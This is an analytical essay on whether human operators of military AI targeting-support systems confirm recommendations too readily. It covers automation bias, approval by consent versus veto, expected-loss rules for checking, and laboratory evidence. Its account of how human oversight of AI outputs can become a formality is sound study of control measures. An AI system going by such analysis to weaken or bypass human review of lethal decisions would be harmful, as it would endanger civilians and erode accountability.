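# The cost of halting an AI recommendation in combat, and whether operators confirm too readily

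## What halting a recommendation means, and the argument that operators rarely do it

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target or an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Such software dates from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). The early systems used elaborate decision trees, while current ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. Israel has used two current systems, Gospel and Lavender, to propose targets in Gaza. Ukraine combines battlefield sensor data in systems such as Delta, and the United States reportedly used its Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

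An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target with no further human action once it is switched on. A decision-support system makes a recommendation that an operator, who may be of any rank, must accept or reject. To confirm is to accept the recommendation so that the action goes ahead. Armed forces present the operator's decision as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, but critics doubt that it works. In September 2026, witnesses told the United States Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. These critics worry that an operator who knows the system makes mistakes, but has no time to check for them, will confirm anyway.

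### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a farm building, an hour after another sensor picked up a radio signal near the same spot. An AI system links the two reports, matches the truck's outline against images of rocket launchers, and adds it to a ranked list of probable launchers. An analyst opens the entry and verifies the intelligence behind it. Lawyers review the proposed strike, a commander approves it, and an aircraft attacks. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* describes this chain of analyst, lawyer and commander for United States forces, and notes that the army's targeting manual gives commanders final approval. British doctrine adds a policy adviser. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that the legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike the target, while the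 policy adviser considers whether they should.

Each of these people can stop the strike on the truck, but they can't undo the software's earlier selection, which listed some vehicles and left out others. Talbert (2026), a United States Army Reserve officer and data scientist, emphasizes this in *The Triage Trap*. Talbert contrasts a commander who sees several plausible targets and misjudges by giving too much weight to the recommended one with a commander who sees only one target and so never had a choice of target. The second commander can't recover the missing options by taking more care when approving the strike.

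Halting a recommendation can mean rejecting it, holding it for checking, or suspending the system. If the operator rejects it, the truck comes off the list. If the operator holds it, perhaps to ask for another drone pass, the truck may drive away or fire its rockets in the meantime. The delay cost is what a force loses by acting late on a recommendation that was correct. Somebody might suspend the system after noticing, say, that it has listed four hay wagons as launchers in one morning. Suspension stops every error that shares the same cause, but it also stops all the correct recommendations the system would have made in the meantime. The decision to suspend requires a judgement about a run of cases, whereas an operator can reject the truck based on a judgement about the truck alone.

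Statistics on operators' behaviour usually cover only some halts. The override rate is the share of recommendations that operators reject or change. If an analyst holds a recommendation about a truck for ten minutes, checks it and then confirms it, the rate does not count this as an override, although critics want operators to do this more often.

### Consent, veto and misplaced trust

Under approval by consent, the system acts only if the operator says yes, whereas under approval by veto, which engineers also call management by exception, it acts unless the operator says no in time. American Patriot air-defence crews in the Iraq war, for example, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution (Cummings, 2006, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*). The Aegis system on American warships also works in seconds, and human supervisors can intervene, according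 to *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, a piece from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

An operator who delays halts the strike if it needs consent, but lets it go ahead if it needs only the absence of a veto. A shortage of time therefore leads directly to unchecked action under veto. Under consent, it does so only if something makes the operator approve the strike instead of waiting. The targeting chain described above requires consent, so the critics have to explain what would make the operator approve.

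One possible reason operators would rarely halt a recommendation is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that result. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as confirming a strike on a hay wagon that the software mistook for a launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, such as when the software misses a real launcher in the next field and nobody looks for it. Halting can prevent only commission errors, because in an omission error there is no recommendation to halt.

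*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) defines the bias more narrowly, as a tendency to defer to the system "despite warning signals or retrievable information to the contrary". By that definition, an operator who confirms a wrong recommendation is mistaken but not biased if there was no sign of the error. Counting every wrong confirmation as bias therefore overstates how often the bias occurs.

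Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is at least as good as a person's. An averse operator halts many recommendations, many of them correct. Soldiers may well be prone to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. That result counts against the expectation that operators will approve whatever appears on the screen.

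### The argument in six steps

The argument that operators confirm too readily appears in many versions. Most of them share this skeleton:

1. The system is imperfect. Some of its recommendations are wrong, and operators know it.
2. Checking whether a particular recommendation is wrong takes time.
3. In combat, lost time is costly.
4. Confirming is quick, and usually right.
5. So operators confirm, mostly without checking.
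6. So the human safeguard catches few of the system's errors.

Nobody of note disputes the first step, but the second depends on what the software shows. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of a maze. If a program's answer is only that a way through exists, a person must solve the maze to check it, but if the program draws the path, the person can check it by following the line. Fok and Weld reviewed the experiments on AI explanations and found that most explanations describe how the program weighed its inputs, which does not help people check the answer. An analyst who learns that the program gave a lot of weight to the truck's outline and little to the radio signal still has to find out whether the truck is a rocket launcher.

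The third step covers situations that have little in common. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact. Proponents of AI expect faster detection to give leaders more time to decide, but Amoroso and colleagues point out that checking the alarms may use up the minutes saved. Even a very accurate detector will occasionally raise a false alarm, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether a particular alarm is real. Because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, somebody must check every alarm. This takes longer when the software is opaque, since the checker must first work out why it raised the alarm.

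Induced scarcity comes from superiors. In Gaza, for example, Israeli commanders pressed reviewers to keep pace with the machine's output and judged them by the number of targets they produced, according to press investigations. The evidence is contested, and Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect. If the distinction is sound, the third step holds partly because of the nature of war and partly because of decisions that commanders could change.

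How much freedom they have depends on the enemy. ARI considers a rule that would force a five-second pause on American systems, and concludes that it would be a handicap if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed. It also notes that American systems already work with delays caused by poor communications and limited computing power near the front. Talbert separates missile defence, where seconds determine who survives, from deliberate strikes, where a wrong decision can do far more harm than a late one. The third step is strongest for missile defence, but much of the public worry is about deliberate strikes.

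The argument is weakest between its fourth and sixth steps. The fact that most recommendations are right does not make it sensible to skip every check, because an operator could check only the doubtful ones. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) models a reviewer who looks quickly at an AI's draft, estimates the risk of an error, and checks further only if that risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises as the reviewer's time becomes scarcer and falls as missed errors become more serious. Such a reviewer could confirm nearly everything and still catch most errors, provided that the drafts that looked doubtful were the wrong ones.

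So the argument also depends on a premise its advocates seldom state, that wrong recommendations look much like right ones. There is some evidence for this. Kahn and colleagues note that present AI errors are often plausible but false outputs. An enemy can also use decoys to make wrong recommendations look right, and Talbert cites accounts of Chinese exercises in which dummy artillery drew strikes away from the real guns. But how far the premise holds will differ from one system to the next, and general reasoning can't settle that.

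### What its advocates conclude

Writers who accept the argument draw different lessons from it. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the operator's approval becomes a "procedural façade of control". They want to restore the conditions for real judgement through interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear allocation of responsibility and training in scepticism. Summers argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed and should redesign that standard before the systems are fully integrated. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval of a single strike comes too late to matter, because algorithms have by then positioned forces and ranked targets. They add that requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive.

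The most radical version comes from Santoro (2026), in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Santoro, a professor of management, calls late human overrides the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. In the essay's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. Defenders of human control say that a soldier can read the context: the van's movements, its timing, its distance from known threats. Santoro replies that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can learn them too, and if the situation is so new that the model fails, a single person under fire is unlikely to do better. On this view, the number of missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians should be set in doctrine beforehand, and the operator should watch for signs that the whole system is going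 wrong. Of the three kinds of halt, Santoro in effect gives up on rejecting single recommendations and keeps suspension.

This is a good argument against an operator who has, in Santoro's words, "no more information than the system itself possesses", but some operators have more, or can get it. For example, an analyst may be able to radio a patrol within sight of the van, and holding the recommendation gives the analyst the two minutes needed to do it. Santoro also presents no data on how often operators' rejections turn out to be right, so the essay explains why late overrides might fail but does not show that they do.

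### Three explanations of a low override rate

Suppose that a unit's records show operators rejecting 2% of recommendations. It is tempting to read this as proof of rubber-stamping. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that operators reject, and *f* the share of right ones that they reject. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The sixth step of the argument is a claim about *c*, but many values of *c* are consistent with the same override rate. For example, three imaginary units might each reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations. In the first, the system made 20 errors and the operators caught them all. In the second, it made 100 errors and they caught 20. In the third, it also made 100 errors, but all 20 rejected recommendations were correct, so the operators caught no errors. A flawless operator's override rate equals the system's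 error rate, so operators should seldom override a good system.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's reliance on an AI as the probability of following it in cases where its recommendation differs from a human one. By this definition, an analyst who studied the footage, took the truck for a launcher and then confirmed the recommendation did not rely on the AI. To judge whether a unit's operators confirm too readily, one would need to know what they thought before they saw the recommendation and what the target really was, and a count of overrides includes neither.

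If the rate is low and errors do get through, at least three explanations are available.

The first explanation is that confirming is the reasonable choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of thinking a task through against the benefit, and that overreliance results from this choice rather than being an inevitable product of human cognition. Sometimes the choice is plainly correct. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how United States Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than they can. Such a policy will sometimes produce a bad outcome. Fok and Weld therefore separate outcome-graded reliance,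 judged by whether the person followed the AI only when it was right and always when it was right, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether following it was a sound policy. By the second standard, an operator who confirms a wrong recommendation may still have relied on the AI appropriately.

The second explanation is that operators are biased and check less than their own interests and orders call for. Cummings considered this a particular danger in command and control, where problems are large and time is short, and added that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the harm they do. A Military Times opinion piece, *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that the skills needed to supervise the system decay. The review *Complacency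 and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. But calling operators biased requires a standard for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. By that standard, people with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first and more efficiently over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

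The third explanation is that the organisation leaves operators no real choice. Talbert observes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default, and that no interface will help if hesitating harms an operator's career. Amoroso and colleagues write that an operator whose override goes wrong is personally blamed, while one who confirmed a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that oversight in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran meets the formal requirement of a human in the loop, but that incentives, political pressure and other factors undermine that oversight.

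These explanations lead one to expect different things when circumstances change.

| What changes | If confirming is reasonable | If the operator is biased | If the organisation leaves no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking becomes quicker | Operators check more and catch more errors | Operators leave many easy checks unused | Little changes while quotas and penalties stay |
| Operators learn that the system has become less accurate | Overrides rise to match | Overrides rise too little or too late | Operators voice doubts and go on confirming |
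| Contrary evidence is already on the screen | Operators act on it | Operators miss it or explain it away | Operators see it and confirm all the same |
| Superiors stop punishing hesitation | Little changes | Little changes | Overrides rise |

Some findings do not show whether operators are sensible or biased. For example, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, tested the hypothesis that people planning missile strikes rely more on automation as time runs short, which both kinds of operator would do.

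The explanations can also be true together. An operator whose promotion depends on output has good personal reasons to confirm, and so acts reasonably within a bad system that someone else created. The test is whether a commander who knew everything the operator knew, and who answered for the civilians as well as the mission, would also have confirmed without a check. If so, a check really was not worth the delay. If the commander would have waited, the operator's haste came from the incentives, and changing them should reduce it.

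## Decision theory: when checking is worth the delay

A commander answers for both civilians and the mission. If an analyst confirms a recommendation without checking it, the strike may hit the wrong people, but if the analyst takes time to check a recommendation that was right, the target may get away. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, compares these losses by multiplying each by its probability. The calculation is simple, though people can disagree a good deal about the probabilities and the size of the losses.

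### The rule

In the earlier example, an AI system listed a truck as a rocket launcher. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong, and *L* the harm of striking the truck if it is. An analyst who confirms at once faces an expected loss of *pL*, which is the average loss over many such cases.

An analyst who checks will catch an error with some chance *d*. Harm then comes only from the errors that the check misses, so the expected loss from wrong recommendations falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. But the recommendation may be right, with probability 1 − *p*, and then the check does damage. The force bears the delay cost, *D*, and there is a chance *f* that the check misleads the analyst into rejecting a real launcher, which loses a further *M*. Checking pays when

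*pL* > *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)(*D* + *fM*)

Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides leaves

*pdL* > (1 − *p*)(*D* + *fM*)

and dividing by (1 − *p*) and by *dL* gives the rule:

*p*/(1 − *p*) > (*D* + *fM*)/(*dL*)

The left side is the odds that the recommendation is wrong. The right side is the loss from checking a correct recommendation, divided by the gain from checking a wrong one.

As an invented example, suppose the system is wrong one time in ten, so the odds of an error are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. A wrong strike counts as 100 units of harm and the loss of a real launcher as 20. A check catches half of the errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly rejects one correct recommendation in twenty (*f* = 0.05). An expected loss from delay of 2 units then corresponds to a one-in-ten chance that the launcher escapes during the check, and a loss of 10 units to an even chance.

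| Situation | *D* | *d* | Right side of the rule | Expected loss if the analyst confirms | Expected loss if the analyst checks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck will probably stay | 2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 10 | 7.7 | Check |
| The truck may well leave | 10 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 10 | 14.9 | Confirm |
| The truck will probably stay, but the check is hasty | 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 10 | 10.7 | Confirm |

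The system is equally unreliable in all three rows, and the analyst knows it. So operators who confirm the output of a system they know to be faulty are not necessarily being unreasonable. When hasty checks have become too superficial to catch much, the analyst is right to stop making them, but a commander could make checking worthwhile again by allowing time for a proper check.

An analyst can usually make a partial check, continuing as long as each extra minute raises the chance of catching an error enough to justify the delay. Suppose a one-minute look at the footage catches 30% of errors, with a delay loss of 0.5. The expected loss is then 8.35, which is worse than the 7.7 from a full check but better than the 10 from confirming blind. If the truck's engine has just started and the delay loss from a full check is now 10, the quick look is still worthwhile. Lack of time for a full check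 is therefore a weaker reason to confirm blind than it seems.

An analyst can also check only the recommendations that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. In 900 cases the picture is clear and the chance of error is 4%; in the other 100 it is blurred and the chance is 64%. Even at the high delay cost of 10, the analyst should check the blurred cases, because their odds of being wrong are nearly 1.8 and the threshold for checking is only 0.22. Checking only those cases would cost about 7,200 units in total, compared with 10,000 for confirming everything and 14,900 for checking everything.

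The military literature has few real figures for such a calculation, but *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) provides some from a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor in each milk tank alerts the control room when the tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 sensors fails and reports a tank as empty when it still holds milk. Flushing that tank costs 5,040 shekels on average. Walking over to look inside takes fifteen minutes, and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty.

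The alert is true 99.975% of the time. If looking into the tank always shows whether the alert is true, the rule makes a check worthwhile only when the odds of a false alert are at least 750/5,040, or about 0.15. The actual odds are 0.00025. Operators estimated that they correctly remembered which tanks they had filled nine times in ten, but even when an operator remembers filling the tank, the odds rise only to about 0.002. Douer and colleagues conclude that the operator should always press the button, even when suspicious. Checking such a reliable alert would be worthwhile only if the harm it prevented were about 4,000 times the loss caused by checking. The harm from spoiled milk is smaller than that, but a commander might well judge the harm from a strike on a crowded building to be that large.

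### Giving civilian harm too little weight

Suppose that, of the 100 units of *L* in the truck calculation, 80 are harm to civilians and 20 are the wasted missile and the warning that the strike gives the real launcher's crew. An operator who counts civilian harm at a quarter of its proper weight will put the loss at 20 + 20 = 40. At the lower delay cost, this raises the right side of the rule from 0.06 to 0.15, so the operator confirms when a check was worth making. This can happen even if the operator calculates perfectly and doesn't trust the machine too much. With these numbers, the operator will skip the check if they count civilian harm at less than about 43% of its proper weight.

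Economists treat this as a conflict of interest between the person who does the checking and the institution that bears the consequences. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker and an institution with separate payoffs, where the worker chooses how much effort to put into verifying an AI's output. More effort catches more errors but is a greater burden on the worker, who must also redo the task after finding an error. An operator who rejected the truck would similarly have to find another target.

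An operator who fears prosecution may have the opposite bias, giving a wrong strike more weight than it deserves and delaying strikes that would have protected troops or civilians elsewhere. Anyone trying to correct a bias in these weights first needs to know its direction.

### Where the delay cost comes from

Combat is not uniformly urgent, and the delay cost has several sources, which give commanders very different amounts of freedom.

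An incoming missile leaves almost no time to check. Active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which shield armoured vehicles, destroy rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. ARI exempts such systems from its proposed five-second pause because physics limits how long they have to respond. A person can't catch any errors in that time, so *d* is close to zero and no realistic odds would justify a check. The useful human decision comes earlier, when a commander chooses where and when to switch the system on.

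Civil aviation has a similar arrangement but allows slightly more time. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the collision-avoidance system that advises airline pilots to climb when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots are supposed to start climbing within five seconds, and may disregard the advice only if they are definitely sure it is wrong. In effect, the rule settles the general case in advance and leaves the pilot to watch for obvious exceptions.

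With a fleeting target, such as the truck, the harm from delay depends on how likely the target is to move and how much its escape would matter. Commanders can sometimes reduce that harm without rushing the check by keeping a drone over the truck, so that the force can strike it later if it drives off. Tracking is not enough for a launcher that is about to fire, because it would not save the people under the rockets. Delay usually does little harm when the target is a bridge or an ammunition depot, because it will still be there the next morning.

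Even the depot can seem urgent when recommendations queue up. If a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, one arrives every 86 seconds. The 1,000 is a round number chosen for the arithmetic, but it is plausible given reports of the first day of the 2026 war against Iran. One analyst who spends twenty minutes on each recommendation can't keep up, but about 14 posts staffed round the clock could cover the 333 hours of work a day. That would take 42 people working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for days off.

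Fourteen posts is the bare minimum. They provide 336 hours of work against a need of 333, so a backlog would form whenever recommendations arrived in a bunch. The calculation also leaves out lawyers, commanders and the drones that some checks require. However, if analysts gave the full twenty minutes only to the 100 most doubtful recommendations, two posts would be enough on average. For planned strikes, the shortage of time is therefore partly a staffing choice, which Amoroso and colleagues call induced scarcity. A force that can afford the software and the bombs would find it hard to argue that it can't afford 42 analysts. Training them takes time, so a shortage is easier to justify in the first week of a war than in its second year.

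### The fear of a faster enemy

Another argument for haste, which has official backing in the United States, is that an enemy who doesn't stop to check will win. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the military's AI strategy memo of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said "Speed wins; speed dominates" and added that the department now treats barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting as operational risks. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the memo measures success by how fast the forces adopt new technology, not by whether it works reliably.

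These statements mostly concern the speed of adoption, meaning how soon a tool reaches the troops and how often its makers update it. That speed doesn't determine how long an analyst may look at one truck, since a force could adopt new software within weeks and still allow twenty minutes per target. Fast adoption does affect checking indirectly, because a force that cuts its testing short knows less about the error rate *p*, which is usually a reason to check more.

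A fast enemy makes delaying a particular strike more harmful only if it can use the minutes that the check takes. In an artillery duel it can, because the side that fires first may destroy the other before it can fire. If the target is a warehouse fifty kilometres behind the front, the enemy can do little in twenty minutes. Speed may also have a cumulative benefit, because a force that consistently decides faster keeps its enemy off balance. But that is a reason to hurry only the decisions that upset the enemy's plans, and a list of 1,000 targets will include many whose destruction would not upset them.

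Even where the argument holds, both sides need not give up checking. Suppose a check itself adds 2 units of loss if the enemy also checks its strikes, and 10 if it doesn't. By the numbers in the table, each side should check if it expects the other to check, and confirm if it expects the other to confirm. Both patterns are stable, but mutual checking leaves each side with an expected loss of 7.7 instead of 10. Mutual checking is difficult in practice because neither side can see how long the other's analysts spend on a target, and each has an interest in appearing fast. Each side's expectations about the enemy may therefore do as much as the enemy's actual speed to make both sides confirm without checking.

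### The operator's own cost of saying no

Some of the burden of delay falls on the operator personally. In the cheese factory, a check meant climbing a ladder and leaving the control room for a quarter of an hour on a busy morning. For an analyst, it may mean telephoning an impatient superior. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, study a similar choice among shoppers who can look into a recommended product before buying it. In their model, a check always reveals the truth, and a shopper checks only if the burden of doing so is no greater than the expected loss from accepting blindly. Shoppers with little time buy without checking, while the others check first. Two analysts with the same character and training may likewise treat the same recommendation differently because one has a longer queue.

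Blame is a less visible drawback. People often blame someone more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it, and the design of the approval process determines which of these a mistake looks like. Inagaki reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, in which consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. Under consent, the system acts only if the operator approves, whereas under veto, an operator who does nothing lets the action proceed.

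| What superiors punish more | Effect under approval by consent | Effect under approval by veto |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that the operator caused by acting | The operator withholds the yes, so fewer strikes go ahead | The operator withholds the no, so more strikes go ahead |
| Harm that the operator failed to prevent | The operator says yes, for fear of letting a threat through | The operator says no, for fear of letting a wrong strike through |

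An operator who mainly fears blame for acting will thus be cautious under consent and permissive under veto. This makes it harder to explain why operators would confirm too readily under consent, as critics fear in Gaza. Blame may depend more on what is customary than on whether the operator has to act to approve or to refuse. Where everyone approves nearly everything, operators feel they would have to defend a refusal. Amoroso and colleagues describe an organisation of this kind when they write that an operator is personally blamed for an override that goes wrong.

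Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at a cheese factory (an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer). In one incident, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a full tank of milk. Obeying was the best policy, but everyone interviewed except the operator thought the action wrong and held the person who had acted largely or fully responsible. In another, an operator doubted an alert, went to check and found that the tank really was empty. Most of the five approved of the check, but the supervisor, the finance officer and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the fifteen minutes lost. The operator therefore risked blame either way, and rather more for confirming the alert than for checking it. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, and five people in a dairy can't settle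 how armies assign blame, but the answers show that blame can push operators towards too much checking.

### Who should decide, and how much the operator contributes

Before asking whether an operator should check the machine, a designer might ask which of the two should decide. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for detecting faults that also applies to recommendations. The designer gives the task to whichever has the better expected value, calculated from the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

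An invented case shows why the last of these inputs matters. Suppose the software misses 10% of real launchers and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for launchers, while an analyst working alone misses 20% but mistakes only 2%. A missed launcher is a loss of 20 units and a wrong strike a loss of 100, as before. If 200 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the software's errors lose 4,400 units and the analyst's 2,400, so the analyst should decide. If 800 are launchers, the software's errors lose 2,600 units and the analyst's 3,600, so the software should decide. The better choice changes even though the error rates stay the same, so a system that was the right choice against an armoured column in open country may be the wrong one in a town full of delivery vans.

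Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a joint decision comes from the human. Their measure uses entropy, a mathematical expression of how unpredictable something is. If an observer who knows the machine's recommendation can predict the final action perfectly, the human has contributed nothing. The human share is

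human share = uncertainty about the action once the recommendation is known ÷ total uncertainty about the action

The human share is 0% for an operator who always follows the machine and 100% for one who ignores it. If software flags 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and an operator strikes 98 of those and none of the others, the human share is about 3%.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a model weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and ask what share an ideally rational operator would have. The share depends mainly on sensitivity, which is how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the ideal share falls below 20%. When the two are equally good, it is roughly 40% to 60%, and it is higher still when they are equally poor, because a poor machine's advice is of little use. Consent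 and veto produce the same share because the model sets no time limit, so the operator can always say no.

The weight the operator gives each outcome also matters. In one of their cases, the machine is three times as sensitive as the human. If the operator and the software's designers weigh the outcomes alike, the human share is below 10%. If the human's and the machine's thresholds for calling something a target differ more than tenfold, it rises to between 40% and 50%. A rational operator who cares much more about civilians than the designers did should therefore overrule even an excellent system fairly often.

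At international talks on autonomous weapons, the United States delegation conceded part of the point, observing that an operator who reflexively approves every strike exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. The dairy example supports this, because its operator should have a share of zero, and the judgement that matters there is in choosing and maintaining the sensors.

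But the human share doesn't measure the quality of decisions. The operator in the example would score 3% whether the two rejected vehicles were hay wagons or real launchers, and an operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%. A low share can show that the human role exists only on paper, but the measure can't show whether a larger role would save lives.

Real people also depart from the ideal. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students in Tel Aviv sort factory items into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle on a screen, with advice from a classification system. Each student sorted 100 items with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting an intact one.

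| Student's own ability | System | Ideal human share | Observed human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students with low ability interfered far too much with the accurate system. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the system's advice every time, so they confirmed too rarely rather than too readily. However, they had up to thirty seconds for each item and saw after every answer whether it was correct, whereas an analyst may never learn whether a judgment about a strike was correct. They also risked no trouble with a superior by disagreeing with the system. The result is evidence against the idea that people naturally defer to machines, but it doesn't show what they do when time is short.

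### What the models leave out

Time is the most obvious omission. Sheridan and Parasuraman's list of inputs does not include it, and Douer and Meyer say their model ignores it. The rule for checking does include the harm from delay, but only as a fixed number. In combat that harm changes from minute to minute, and the operator has to estimate it while doing the check. Deciding whether to check takes time too, which is a good reason to settle most cases in advance.

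The models also assume that the operator knows how often the system is wrong. An error rate from desert trials may not hold in a city, or once the enemy starts building decoys. The chance of catching an error also depends on what the checker can see. Douer and Meyer assume that the human and the machine draw on unrelated evidence, such as an optical image and a radio signal. An analyst who looks again at the image that fooled the software may make the same mistake, although Amoroso and colleagues point to images that deceive AI systems but would not fool a person.

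A rule that considers each recommendation separately undervalues checking, because a check can also reveal faults that affect other recommendations. In the example of the truck that may well leave, checking has an expected loss 4.9 units higher than confirming. But if there is one chance in a hundred that the check will expose a fault that would otherwise cause ten more wrong strikes, that chance lowers the expected loss from checking by 10 units, which makes checking the better choice. An operator who confirms without checking misses the evidence that would justify suspending the system, and will probably never find out.

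Calculating expected loss requires measuring dead civilians and escaped launchers on the same scale, which many people reject. They may hold that a force must take certain precautions even if launchers escape as a result, so the rule applies only to checks beyond that minimum. People who accept a common scale still have to decide who assigns the values, and the people being bombed have no say in them.

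Finally, checking may change the error rate of the recommendations themselves. Gao and Ma find that making checks less burdensome can lead a seller who commits to a policy in advance to make more false recommendations, depending on how that burden varies among shoppers. A targeting system earns no commission, but the people who configure it choose how doubtful a vehicle can be and still be listed. If they know that analysts will check carefully, they may set the threshold lower. The analysts would then catch more errors than before, but they would also face a longer queue and a higher *p*.

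## Laboratory experiments on imperfect automation and time pressure

Douer and Meyer's students had up to thirty seconds for each item, and the less able ones followed an accurate system less often than they should have. In other experiments, people had less time or several tasks at once, and many followed a computer that was plainly wrong. It is less clear whether lack of time causes this, because experiments that vary the time available have produced conflicting results.

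### Wrong prompts beside correct gauges

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

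*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), known as omission errors, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. The aid was still worth having, because students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it.

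The students thought that only about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was about 94%, so too much faith in the machine does not seem to explain these errors. A shift in responsibility may explain them better, because students who reported on the questionnaire that they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

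The rule for checking gives a rough idea of whether the students were sensible to skip the check. Since the gauges were infallible, a check was worthwhile if the probability of a wrong instruction exceeded the loss from looking away from the joystick divided by the loss from a wrong response. That probability was 6/88, or about 0.07, but the students estimated it at about 0.22. By their estimate, skipping the check made sense only if a glance did more than about a fifth as much damage as pressing the wrong button. A glance is unlikely to do that much damage, but Skitka didn't assign a value to either loss, so the experiment can't show whether the students were right.

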